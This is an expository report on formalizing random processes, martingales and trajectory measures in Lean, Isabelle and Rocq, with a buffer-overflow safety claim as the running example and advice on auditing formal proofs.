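# Formalized stochastic processes, martingales and Markov chains in proof assistants

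## Random processes, proof assistants and the example used throughout

A random process is a quantity that changes over time partly by chance, such as the length of a queue or a gambler's wealth. Probability theory has many theorems about how far such quantities wander and how likely they are to cross a threshold. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step. Formalizing a theorem means stating it and fully proving it in such a program. Mathematicians have formalized a good part of the theory of random processes, mostly in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025. Lean's shared mathematics library is called Mathlib.

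Formalizing random processes in a proof assistant is useful to anyone who has to show that a system with random behavior is safe. A proof gives a bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold as long as the mathematical model fits the system. Simulation only estimates that probability, and the estimate is poor when failures are rare.

### A buffer that should not fill

The example used throughout this report is a buffer with 10 places, such as the memory where a network device keeps packets waiting to be sent. The buffer starts with 3 items. At each clock tick, it gains one item with probability 0.4 or loses one with probability 0.6, regardless of what happened earlier. The process stops when the buffer is empty, which is harmless, or full, which is a failure. The safety claim is that the probability of the buffer filling before it empties is below 5%.

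The claim is plausible because losses are more likely than gains, but this alone does not establish the number 5. Seven gains in a row would fill the buffer and have a probability of about 0.16%. Infinitely many longer routes to 10 include losses, and each adds a little to the total probability, so a proof has to bound the whole sum.

### Outcomes, events and averages

If U stands for a gain and D for a loss, the possible outcomes of two ticks are UU, UD, DU and DD, with probabilities 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36. A probability space consists of the set of outcomes, usually written Ω, a σ-algebra and a probability measure. The σ-algebra is the collection of events to which the model assigns a probability. It contains Ω, the complement of every event in it, and the union of any sequence of its events. The probability measure gives each event a number from 0 to 1 and gives Ω probability 1. If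 no two events in a sequence can happen together, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities.

With four outcomes, one can take all 16 subsets as events. Smaller σ-algebras are used to represent partial knowledge. An observer who has seen only the first tick can tell whether an event has occurred only for four events: the empty set, {UU, UD}, {DU, DD} and Ω. These four events also form a σ-algebra.

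A random variable is a measurable function on the outcomes. For example, the contents of the buffer after two ticks are a random variable with value 5 for UU, 3 for UD and DU, and 1 for DD. "Measurable" means that for every measurable set of values, the outcomes that the function maps into that set form an event. Every function is measurable when all 16 subsets are events, but this one is not measurable with only the observer's four events, because only UU leads to 5 and {UU} is not among the four. After one tick, nobody can know that the buffer will hold 5. The expectation of a random variable is its average weighted by probability, here 5 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.48 + 1 × 0.36 = 2.6.

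"Almost surely" means with probability 1, which is weaker than "in every case". For example, the buffer could go 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on forever. The chance that it keeps this up for 2n ticks is 0.24ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so this run almost surely does not happen, although the model allows it. The buffer almost surely stops, but this needs a separate proof, even though each run that never stops has probability 0. Each time the buffer is back at 3, it could go down to 2 and return instead of up to 4 and back. There are therefore uncountably many runs that never stop, more than any sequence can list, and the additivity of a measure applies only to sequences of events.

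A random process is a family of random variables on one probability space, one for each time. In the example, these are X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, where Xₙ is the number of items after n ticks. Each Xₙ is a function of the outcome, so a single outcome determines the number of items at every tick, and that sequence of numbers is one whole run.

Mathlib follows these definitions closely. In the Lean community's user guide, *Basic probability in Mathlib*, a σ-algebra on Ω is a `MeasurableSpace Ω`, an event is a measurable set, and a real-valued process is a function `X : ι → Ω → ℝ`, where ι is an index set of times. Mathlib keeps the parts of a probability space separate. Tao (2023), in *Should there be a ProbabilitySpace class?*, looked for a single object called a probability space, could not find one, and started to write his own. Keeping the parts separate helps safety work because one can put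 several probability measures on the same Ω and compare, say, a buffer that gains with probability 0.4 and one that gains with probability 0.45.

### Why whole runs need more than basic measure theory

The basics of probability are no longer the obstacle. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), a formalization of a probability textbook, could take many of the book's results from Mathlib. One was the strong law of large numbers, by which averages of independent repetitions almost surely approach the expectation. The textbook assumes joint independence, while Mathlib's version requires only pairwise independence, so the project had to prove that joint independence implies pairwise independence before applying the existing theorem.

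The buffer claim requires more because the buffer can take any number of ticks to fill or empty. With a limit of twenty ticks, there would be about a million outcomes, and a computer could add up the probabilities of those in which the buffer fills before it empties. Without a limit, the outcomes are infinite sequences of gains and losses, each with probability 0, so one cannot define the measure by listing the probabilities of outcomes, as one can for two ticks. A theorem has to produce the trajectory measure, the probability distribution over infinite runs, from the one-tick probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.

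Knowing the distribution at each tick would not be enough either. A fair coin tossed afresh at every tick and a fair coin tossed once and left on the table both show heads with probability one half at every tick. The first almost surely shows heads eventually, but the second has only an even chance of ever doing so. Most safety claims are about whether something ever happens, so they depend on how the states at different ticks are related. One can study this relationship through the random variables or through their joint distribution, a measure on the product of the state spaces of all times. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) calls this a duality, and the project added definitions to Mathlib so that users can work with the random variables directly.

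A theory of random systems must also separate rules that use only the past from rules that require knowledge of the future. An operator might divert traffic as soon as the buffer holds 8 items, which uses only the past. Diverting traffic one tick before the buffer fills would work much better, but nobody can follow that rule because it depends on the next tick. The theory excludes such rules by using a filtration, a growing family of σ-algebras that records what an observer knows at each time. The observer's four events above would be the filtration's entry for tick 1. Filtrations also make it possible to define a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. Many bounds that hold without a deadline rely on martingales or closely related processes.

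### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof includes every step down to the axioms and the rules of logic, even those that a journal proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that there are too many steps for a person to check by hand, so a computer checks them. A new proof can build on existing results in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, instead of starting from the axioms. Hales estimates that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

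In Lean, the user writes a statement and then proves it with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction". Tactics may search for a proof in complicated ways, but together they build a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument in Lean's small core language. The core checker then checks this term and accepts or rejects it. (Most writers call this program the kernel, but this report avoids that word because it has another meaning in probability.) As the Lean reference manual explains, a bug in a tactic does not endanger the soundness of the system, because the core checker would reject any invalid term that resulted.

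Rocq has the same division of labour, which is called the de Bruijn criterion. To believe a proof, one needs to trust only the small checker, not the search. Isabelle belongs to a different tradition, which *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) defends. Its theorems form a protected data type. Only the functions that carry out the rules of inference can create a value of that type, so the program does not need to store proofs.

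If the core checker accepts a proof and has no faults itself, the statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file and in everything the file imports. The checker has had faults, however. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a nearly century-old question about whole numbers, which he had produced with the help of AI and which Lean accepted. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explained that the core checker had skipped a check that Lean's logic requires, and that the logic itself was sound. He and his colleagues pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Lean has since gained four additional checkers. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports a formal proof that everything one of them accepts has a model in set theory.

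Someone with an honest safety claim is unlikely to run into such a fault, since the Collatz proof had to bypass Lean's normal input to reach it. A wrong statement is a more likely problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. No proof of a false statement like this will compile. It is more worrying when the statement is true but isn't the one the reader has in mind, because its proof can compile. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of those 290 does not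 state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

AI has made it more important to read the statements of theorems. Hales notes that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, came to 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Nobody will read all of that, and nobody needs to if someone reads the statement and the definitions it uses. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise the related concern that a Lean proof which compiles may not correspond to the English proof it is supposed to translate. This matters less for a safety claim than for a mathematics paper, because the bound holds if the formal statement is the right one, whatever the English argument was. But the formal statement is also a translation, and the core checker cannot compare it with what its author meant.

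### The claim in Lean

Here is the conclusion of the buffer claim in Lean. The comment after each double hyphen, which Lean ignores, gives the English reading.

```
open MeasureTheory

def FillsRarely                       -- "The buffer rarely fills" means, for
    {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]   --   a set Ω of outcomes with a σ-algebra,
    (P : Measure Ω)                   --   a measure P on its events
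    [IsProbabilityMeasure P]          --   that gives Ω the value 1,
    (X : ℕ → Ω → ℕ) :                 --   and a count X n ω for tick n, outcome ω,
    Prop :=                           --   the following statement:
  P {ω | ∃ n, X n ω = 10} < 5 / 100   -- "some tick n has X n ω = 10" has
                                      --   probability below 5%.
```

The user supplies whatever is in round brackets, and Lean works out whatever is in curly brackets. Square brackets mark assumptions that Lean looks up among the facts it already has, as *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (2022) explains for newcomers. The symbol ∃ means "there is", and nothing limits the n that follows it, so the statement sets no deadline.

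The English claim is that the buffer "fills before it empties", while the Lean version is only that it "is at 10 at some tick". The two are equivalent because the buffer stops at 0, so a run that reaches 10 cannot have emptied first. They would not be equivalent for a buffer that starts up again after emptying.

`FillsRarely` is only a definition, and it does not include the starting value 3 or the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. It is true of a process that stays at 0 and false of one that stays at 10. The theorem to prove has the form "if X starts at 3 and moves by the buffer's rule, then `FillsRarely P X`". The rule can be written as a Markov kernel, which measurably assigns each state a probability distribution over outcomes. From 3, it assigns probability 0.4 to 4 and 0.6 to 2.

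This hypothesis is easy to get wrong. Suppose the author writes a loss as X − 1 and forgets to stop the process at 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. (The Lean community's guide warns that the number type Mathlib uses for probabilities behaves the same way.) The buffer then stays at 0 until the next gain and almost surely fills eventually. The claim is false for that buffer, so the author cannot prove it and finds the mistake.

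The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the author does require the buffer to stay at 0 once it gets there, but also requires a gain with probability 0.4 from every state, including 0. No process satisfies both conditions, since the buffer reaches 0 with positive probability. A theorem about all such processes is then vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of the 5% bound, or of a bound of one in a billion. Constructing a process that meets the hypotheses rules this out.

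## Choosing a proof assistant and checking that a theorem is really proved

Anyone who wants to prove the buffer claim must first choose a proof assistant. The choice is hard to reverse because a Lean proof does not run in Isabelle or Rocq, so most people choose the system that already has the mathematics they need. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib's large body of mathematics as the main reason for using Lean. The choice is less obvious for probability, since all three systems have substantial libraries.

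### Lean, Isabelle and Rocq compared

Mathlib is a single library with one set of definitions, so its measure theory, Markov kernels and martingales work with each other and with the analysis and topology they depend on. Most Isabelle users work in Isabelle/HOL, the version for higher-order logic, which comes with a probability library. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection of developments by many people, adds Markov chains, decision processes and martingales. Rocq has two relevant libraries. MathComp-Analysis covers measure and integration, while FormalML, which began at IBM, covers theory behind machine learning, including conditional expectation. Each defines σ-algebras in its own way, so applying a FormalML theorem to a MathComp-Analysis measure requires first proving a link between the two definitions.

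In all three systems, every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from reals to reals". In Lean and Rocq, a type can depend on a value. For example, if more robots arrive at a warehouse at set times, the possible states can differ from one tick to the next. A Lean user can write `S n` for the type of states at tick n, and a run is then a function that gives an element of `S n` for each n. Isabelle/HOL's simple types cannot depend on n, so its users put all the states into one large type and describe the states at each tick as a subset of it.

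Dependent types also have a drawback. Lean treats `S (n + 0)` and `S n` as the same type, because its definition of addition computes n + 0 directly, but it does not treat `S (0 + n)` and `S n` as the same type. The user has to convert between those two by hand, even though 0 + n = n is an easy theorem. This problem doesn't arise for the buffer, which has the same 11 states at every tick.

The systems also differ in where they keep the σ-algebra. Mathlib attaches it to the type, so once the user has declared a σ-algebra on Ω, Lean finds it whenever a theorem needs it. MathComp-Analysis works similarly. In Isabelle, a measure `M` includes its set of points, `space M`, and its collection of events, `sets M`. Mathlib's approach requires less writing when each type has one σ-algebra, but a filtration puts many on the same Ω, and the user has to name the right one each time. Isabelle's users always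 name it, so a filtration adds no extra work, but they repeatedly have to prove that points lie in `space M`.

Isabelle has long had the best general automation. Its Sledgehammer tool selects lemmas that look relevant, passes the goal to external automatic provers and rebuilds in Isabelle any proof they find. Isabelle's simple types help because they are closer to the logics of those provers. Lean and Rocq users have relied more on specialized tactics, such as those for proving linear inequalities or showing that a function is measurable. AI has made this difference less important, and the largest AI-written proofs of 2026 are in Lean.

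Any of the three would work for the buffer. Mathlib is probably the best choice for a model with continuous states or one that needs a lot of other mathematics. Isabelle is a strong choice for finite decision processes, especially if the user wants to extract a running program from the proof. Rocq makes the most sense for a team whose software proofs are already in Rocq.

### How to audit a formal result

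The quickest check on a Lean repository that is meant to prove the buffer claim is to search for `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Lean compiles a file that contains it and only gives a warning. Isabelle uses the same word, and the equivalent in Rocq is `Admitted`.

A text search can miss a gap that goes by another name. For example, van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without proving it, and skips the supporting proofs by openly adding an axiom called `omitted`, which proves any statement. The next step is therefore to list the axioms. Lean's command `#print axioms` prints every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. An ordinary Mathlib theorem uses at most three: `propext` (equivalent statements are equal), `Quot.sound` (related objects become equal in a quotient) and `Classical.choice` (one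 can pick an element of any nonempty type). A forgotten `sorry` appears as `sorryAx`. Other axioms are added deliberately. The tactic `native_decide`, for example, adds one because it relies on the result of compiled code, and the reader has to decide whether to accept that. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` does the same job, and Isabelle's `thm_oracles` finds skipped proofs.

The auditor should also run the proof through a separate checker, because a successful build does not guarantee that everything went through the core checker. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, six of them deceptive. All seven compiled. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and replaying the proof exposed another, which had bypassed the core checker. The remaining three passed every automatic check, and an auditor could have caught them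 only by reading the statement and its definitions.

That reading is the part that takes judgment. Many experts have read Mathlib's own definitions, so the auditor can concentrate on the ones that the repository adds. These take up only a few lines for the buffer, but can run to thousands elsewhere. According to the Xena blog, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully, so the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof of it exists.

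Putting the statement in its own file is a good way to keep the reading short. After Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, volunteers wrote a file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools then confirmed that the long proof proves exactly this statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and replayed all 175,187 files through the core checker. The same method suits a safety claim, where the people responsible for the system would write and read one short file.

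Simple cases can expose mistakes that a reader overlooks. An author who defines the probability of filling for any gain probability p should be able to prove that it is 0 when p = 0 and 1 when p = 1. For p = 1/2, the correct value is 3/10, a classical result about a gambler who starts with 3 coins and stops at 0 or 10. The faulty buffer from the previous section, which restarts after emptying, passes the tests at p = 0 and p = 1 but gives 1 instead of 3/10 at p = 1/2.

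The last check is whether anything satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. `#print axioms` does not list hypotheses, so an author who cannot prove a hard step can assume it, and the list will show no problem. The remedy, as for the contradictory buffer rule in the previous section, is to construct a process that satisfies the hypotheses. It should be the intended process, since a trivial one might satisfy them too. For the buffer, this means constructing the trajectory measure from the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.

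### An infinite average that Lean evaluates to 0

A statement can also be true for an empty reason when its hypotheses are fine. Imagine a buffer with unlimited places in which gains and losses are equally likely. Starting from 3 items, it almost surely empties, but the expected time until it does is infinite. In Mathlib one can nevertheless prove that this expected time is at most 10 ticks:

```
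open MeasureTheory

example {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω] (P : Measure Ω)
    (T : Ω → ℝ)                -- Let T be the time until the buffer is empty.
    (h : ¬ Integrable T P) :   -- If T has no finite expectation,
    ∫ ω, T ω ∂P ≤ 10 := by     --   then "the expectation of T is at most 10".
  rw [integral_undef h]        -- Proof: Mathlib's integral of T is 0,
  norm_num                     --   and 0 is at most 10.
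```

A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets the integral to 0 when the true integral is infinite or does not exist. This simplifies many theorems. For example, the integral of c·f equals c times the integral of f for every real number c and every f, so users can apply the rule without first proving that f is integrable. But an upper bound on an expectation in Mathlib does not establish a bound on the true expectation unless integrability is also proved.

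The author can easily repair the statement by adding `Integrable T P`, which is false for this buffer, to the conclusion, or by using Mathlib's other integral, `∫⁻`, which takes values from 0 to infinity and gives infinity here. Isabelle's standard integral, like Mathlib's, returns 0 for a function that is not integrable. MathComp-Analysis allows infinite values, so the expectation of T is infinite there and the false bound cannot be proved.

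Mathlib has other defaults that matter in probability. A number divided by 0 is 0, and so is the sum of a series that does not converge. The distribution of a random quantity X is the measure that gives each set of values the probability that X falls in it. If X is not measurable, Mathlib in general sets this measure to 0 everywhere. A theorem that bounds the risk of failure through the distribution of X would then hold for any such X, however dangerous the system. For each integral, quotient or distribution in a statement, an auditor should look for the proof that it is well defined.

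### Maintained libraries and separate repositories

A theorem in a separate repository is just as proved as one in Mathlib if it passes the audit, but it may be much harder to use. Mathlib's contributor guide allows no `sorry` in the main branch, and a maintainer must approve every change. Reviewers also ask for generality, such as a lemma that covers many kinds of random walk instead of one. Anyone who changes a definition in Mathlib must also repair everything in the library that depends on it.

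A Lean repository separate from Mathlib works with particular versions of Lean and Mathlib, and someone has to update it when either changes. A person who needs theorems from two such repositories may find that they require different versions, or that each defines a Markov chain differently. Entries in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs also stay separate and keep their own authors, but referees check them on submission and the Archive's maintainers keep them working with new releases of Isabelle.

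Some formalizations belong outside Mathlib. The guide tells contributors to consider whether mathematics departments normally teach or study the material, and suggests a separate repository for work outside the maintainers' expertise or for projects in a hurry. Mathlib had just under 2,000 open proposed changes in September 2025. General theorems about random processes fit Mathlib well, but the model of one network device does not. A sensible project would keep the model and its safety claim in its own repository, import Mathlib, and offer any general lemmas to Mathlib later.

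### AI-written proofs

AI agents now write formal proofs far faster than people do. Fifteen people spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem. *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (Han, 2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with an AI workflow that a team led from Tsinghua University ran between January and August 2026. The workflow formalized the same theorem and three others in about seven months, in 994,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September, took 11 days and is more than five times the size of Mathlib. In October, Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, wrote the 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The formal proof had to depart from the published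 one in 34 noteworthy places.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run at Fermat's Last Theorem. A thousand agents finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. They had a head start from a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions, and 47 lemmas from the September proof. Even so, a theorem about random processes that no library contains is a much smaller obstacle than it was a year ago, as long as someone can state it correctly.

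Review has not sped up to match. Even running the checks can be difficult. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, ran out of memory when he tried to compile the September proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Mathlib permits AI-written contributions, but contributors must name the tool, explain how they used it, and understand and vouch for all the code. According to its guide, as of March 2026 such code fell well short of the library's standards, and bringing it up to them required writing Lean by hand.

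The models have improved since March, but the complaint remains. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. They describe a team that received an AI-written proof about sphere packing, tried to clean it up, and found it easier to start again with AI's help. They also expect little lasting value from the September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had been more hopeful in September, when he told Anthropic that AI formalizations were now robust enough to build on. The two views are compatible, since one can build on a theorem without wanting to read or maintain its proof.

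Axiom is trying to make AI-written code reusable from the start. Its *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from November 2026, presents a 16-million-line library of algebraic geometry with links from the code to the standard reference text. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, two of Avigad's co-authors, have proposed a looser "merely true" library. According to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, it would accept AI-written proofs without human review and delete files that stop compiling after an update. For a safety claim, it is reasonable to take proofs from an unreviewed library like this, because the core checker can check them again, but taking definitions is risky, since an unreviewed definition of "Markov chain" in the statement has to go through the whole audit.

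## Building a probability measure on infinite runs

Mathlib, a reviewed library, has the definitions needed to prove the buffer claim. It contains Markov kernels, which describe a single tick, and a theorem that builds the trajectory measure from them.

### From one tick to finitely many

A Markov kernel κ from a measurable space X to a measurable space Y assigns each x in X a probability measure κ(x) on Y. For every event B in Y, κ(x)(B) must be a measurable function of x. For the buffer, X and Y are both the set of states 0 to 10. In states 1 to 9, the buffer moves with the usual gain and loss probabilities, and in states 0 and 10 it stays where it is with probability 1.

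The measurability condition holds automatically for the buffer, but it matters when the state is, say, a temperature. The probability that the temperature is in B two ticks from now is then the integral of κ(x)(B) over the possible temperatures x one tick from now, and this integral is defined only if κ(x)(B) is measurable in x.

A kernel gives each state exactly one distribution, so it cannot express the contradictory buffer rule from earlier. It can still describe the buffer that restarts after emptying, so that mistake is still possible.

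There are two main ways to join kernels. If κ goes from X to Y and η goes from Y to Z, their composition goes straight from X to Z:

(η ∘ κ)(x)(C) = ∫ η(y)(C) κ(x)(dy)

Composing two kernels averages over the intermediate state y, and the result does not record it. Composing the buffer's kernel with itself gives the distribution after two ticks. The probability of being back at 3 adds the probabilities of "up, down" and "down, up", so the route can't be recovered from it.

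The composition-product keeps the route. Here η may depend on both x and y, and the result is a distribution over pairs (y, z):

(κ ⊗ η)(x)(D) = ∫ η(x, y)(D_y) κ(x)(dy), where D_y is the set of z with (y, z) in D

When there are finitely many states, this multiplies the probabilities along the route. From state 3, the buffer moves to 4, then 5, then back to 4 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. Repeating the operation gives a measure on runs of any finite length.

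Rémy Degenne wrote most of Mathlib's theory of kernels. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) explains that the theory takes up about 10,000 lines and that Mathlib also uses kernels to define independence and conditional distributions. Mathlib's `Kernel` allows measures with any total mass, so a theorem about probabilities also needs the assumption `IsMarkovKernel`. Some operations return the zero kernel when an input fails a technical finiteness condition, but every Markov kernel meets that condition.

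### Why finite runs are not enough

The measures on finite runs give the probability that the buffer fills by a given tick. It is 0.16% by tick 7, 0.44% by tick 9 and 0.77% by tick 11. One could define the probability of ever filling as the limit of these numbers, which exists because the probability of filling by tick n never decreases as n grows.

Other events, such as a restarting buffer filling infinitely often or its average contents converging, depend on the entire run and have no such simple limit. One would have to define the probability of each event separately and then prove that these probabilities are consistent. A single measure on infinite runs assigns probabilities to all of them, and the limit formula for "ever fills" becomes a theorem.

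Once the measure exists, countable additivity can reduce a question about infinite runs to one about finite histories. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, use it to determine when a system almost surely never gets into a certain kind of situation. They split the event that it ever does into countably many pieces, one for each finite history that gets there for the first time. The event has probability 0 exactly when every piece does.

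### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

Let X₀, X₁, X₂, … be sets with σ-algebras. For each n, let κₙ be a Markov kernel from X₀ × … × Xₙ to Xₙ₊₁. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, there is exactly one Markov kernel ξ from X₀ to infinite sequences (x₁, x₂, …) such that, for every n ≥ 1, the first n entries have the distribution κ₀ ⊗ … ⊗ κₙ₋₁. The theorem holds without further conditions on the sets. Each κₙ takes the whole history as input, so the process does not have to be a Markov chain. The buffer's kernels depend only on the latest state.

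*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) starts from cylinders, which are events that depend on only finitely many ticks. "The buffer holds 5 items at tick 2" is a cylinder, but "the buffer ever fills" is not. The measures on finite runs already give each cylinder a probability P. Describing a cylinder about tick 2 as an event about the first seven ticks doesn't change its probability, because the kernels for the extra ticks each have total probability 1. P is also additive, because any two cylinders depend only on the ticks up to some n, and if they are disjoint, their probabilities add up in the measure on runs of length n.

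Carathéodory's extension theorem extends P to a measure on the σ-algebra that the cylinders generate, provided P is countably additive on the cylinders. To show countable additivity, it is enough to prove that P(Aₙ) tends to 0 whenever cylinders A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … have no run in common.

Suppose instead that P(Aₙ) is at least some ε > 0 for every n. The proof finds a run that belongs to all the Aₙ, one state at a time:

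1. Let fₙ(x₁) be the probability of Aₙ if the first tick leads to x₁. The average of fₙ over x₁ is P(Aₙ), which is at least ε.
2. The functions fₙ decrease as n grows, so they have a limit g. By the dominated convergence theorem, the average of g is the limit of the averages of fₙ, so it is also at least ε.
3. A function whose average is at least ε must be at least ε somewhere. There is therefore an x₁ for which fₙ(x₁) ≥ ε for every n at once.
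4. The same argument, starting from x₁, gives an x₂, then an x₃, and so on. However many of these states one fixes, every Aₙ still has probability at least ε.

Each Aₙ depends on finitely many ticks, so once the states at those ticks are fixed, its probability is either 0 or 1. Since that probability is at least ε, it is 1. The run x₁, x₂, … therefore belongs to every Aₙ, which contradicts the assumption that the Aₙ have no run in common.

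The buffer doesn't need this argument because it has only 11 states, so if shrinking cylinders Aₙ have no run in common, some Aₙ is already empty. With infinitely many states, this can fail. For example, if a tick can bring any number of packets, the events "at least n packets arrive at the first tick" are all nonempty, but no run belongs to all of them.

### The theorem in Lean and Isabelle

Much of the difficulty in Lean came from expressing the iterated composition-product κ₀ ⊗ … ⊗ κₙ₋₁. On paper, (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are treated as the same set, but in Lean they are different types, so the associativity of the composition-product cannot be stated without adding conversions.

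Marion avoided this by changing which kernels to compose. For any ticks a and b, `partialTraj` takes a history up to a and gives a distribution over histories up to b. It copies the part that it already has and generates the rest. If b comes before a, it cuts the history short. Going from a to b and then from b to c is now an ordinary composition, and the result equals going from a to c. The infinite version, `traj`, is the theorem's trajectory measure:

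```
κ        : (n : ℕ) → Kernel (Π i : Iic n, X i) (X (n + 1))
             -- for each n, a kernel from the states at ticks 0 to n
             --   to the state at tick n + 1

traj κ a : Kernel (Π i : Iic a, X i) (Π n, X n)
             -- a kernel from the states at ticks 0 to a
             --   to whole runs, including those first states
```

To build the buffer, the user writes kernels that read only the last entry of the history and applies `traj κ 0` to the history containing just the entry 3. The resulting measure is the P in `FillsRarely`, Ω is the set of infinite sequences, and X n ω is the nth entry of ω. This construction ensures that the theorem is not vacuous, and all of it is in Mathlib.

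The proof needed a similar change. The pen-and-paper argument fixes x₁ and then works with runs that start one step later, but in Lean these runs have a new type each time. Marion instead always integrates functions of entire runs and overwrites the entries already fixed, a method adapted from van Doorn and Macbeth's work on integrals in several variables.

A run that continues a history h should almost surely begin with h, but this can fail when any σ-algebra is allowed. Suppose the state space has two points and its only events are the empty set and the whole space. Mathlib gives a set that is not an event the probability of the smallest event containing it, so "the run begins differently from h" gets probability 1. Marion ran into this problem while proving a formula for conditional expectations, and got around it by working with the joint distribution of the history and the run. The buffer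 avoids this problem because each of its states is an event on its own.

Johannes Hölzl had already formalized the theorem in Isabelle, with the same state space at every time step. His kernels take an infinite sequence as input and use only its beginning. This avoids the trouble with types, but anyone continuing a three-step history has to supply an infinite sequence. Marion considers the Lean version more practical for building a Markov chain from a starting distribution.

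If the kernels do not depend on the history, the theorem gives an infinite sequence of independent random variables. Marion extends this to any family of probability measures, even an uncountable one. A sequence of cylinders involves only countably many members of the family, so the proof reduces to the countable case. Shinnar and Trager had constructed such products in Rocq in 2022 by a different method.

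### The Kolmogorov extension theorem

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem requires a first time step and a next step after each one. It therefore doesn't cover continuous time, which has no next step, or processes indexed by all the integers, which have no first step. The Kolmogorov extension theorem covers both cases because its index set T can be any set.

The Kolmogorov extension theorem takes a probability measure P_J for every finite set J of times, which gives the joint distribution of the states at those times. These measures must be consistent, meaning that if H is a subset of J, ignoring the times outside H turns P_J into P_H. The state spaces must usually be Polish, which means that each has a countable dense subset and a topology that comes from a complete metric. Examples are the real line and every finite set. The theorem then gives exactly one measure on whole runs with the joint distributions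 P_J.

The proof again has to show that shrinking cylinders Aₙ with probability at least ε have a run in common. There are no kernels to build the run from, so the proof uses compact sets. In a Polish space, every event contains a compact set with nearly the same probability, so each Aₙ has a compact part Kₙ that leaves out probability at most ε/2ⁿ⁺¹. Together the Kₙ leave out at most ε/2, so K₁, …, Kₙ have a run in common for every n. By compactness, all the Kₙ then have a run in common, and it belongs to every Aₙ.

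When both theorems apply to a model that runs in ticks, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem is usually easier to use because the modeller already has the rule for one tick. Kolmogorov's theorem would require working out all the joint distributions and checking that they are consistent.

Degenne and Peter Pfaffelhuber formalized Kolmogorov's theorem in Lean. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, which uses the theorem to construct Brownian motion, describes their version as more general than the standard ones. The state space can differ from one time to another, which needed no change to the proof, and distinct points in it can be at distance 0. Immler's earlier version, which is in Isabelle's standard probability library, requires the same Polish space at all times.

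The Lean proof of Kolmogorov's theorem began as a separate package, listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, as *kolmogorov_extension4*. Mathlib incorporated Carathéodory's theorem and the definition of a consistent family, and Marion used both. In December 2025 Degenne, Pfaffelhuber and their colleagues were still moving the rest of the Brownian motion project into Mathlib. Kolmogorov's theorem may be in Mathlib by now, so it is worth checking there before adding another dependency.

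### Consistent distributions with no measure on runs

The theorem can fail without the condition on the state spaces. *On the Introduction of Measures in Infinite Product Sets* (Sparre Andersen and Jessen, 1948) gives a counterexample. Doob and Sparre Andersen had each earlier tried to prove the theorem without the condition, but both proofs were incomplete.

It uses a circle of circumference 1, cut into infinitely many pieces C₁, C₂, … that are rotated copies of each other. Two points belong to the same group if they differ by a rational fraction of a full turn. One piece consists of one point chosen from each group, and the others are its rotations by rational fractions of a turn. The pieces are disjoint and cover the circle, but are too irregular to have a length.

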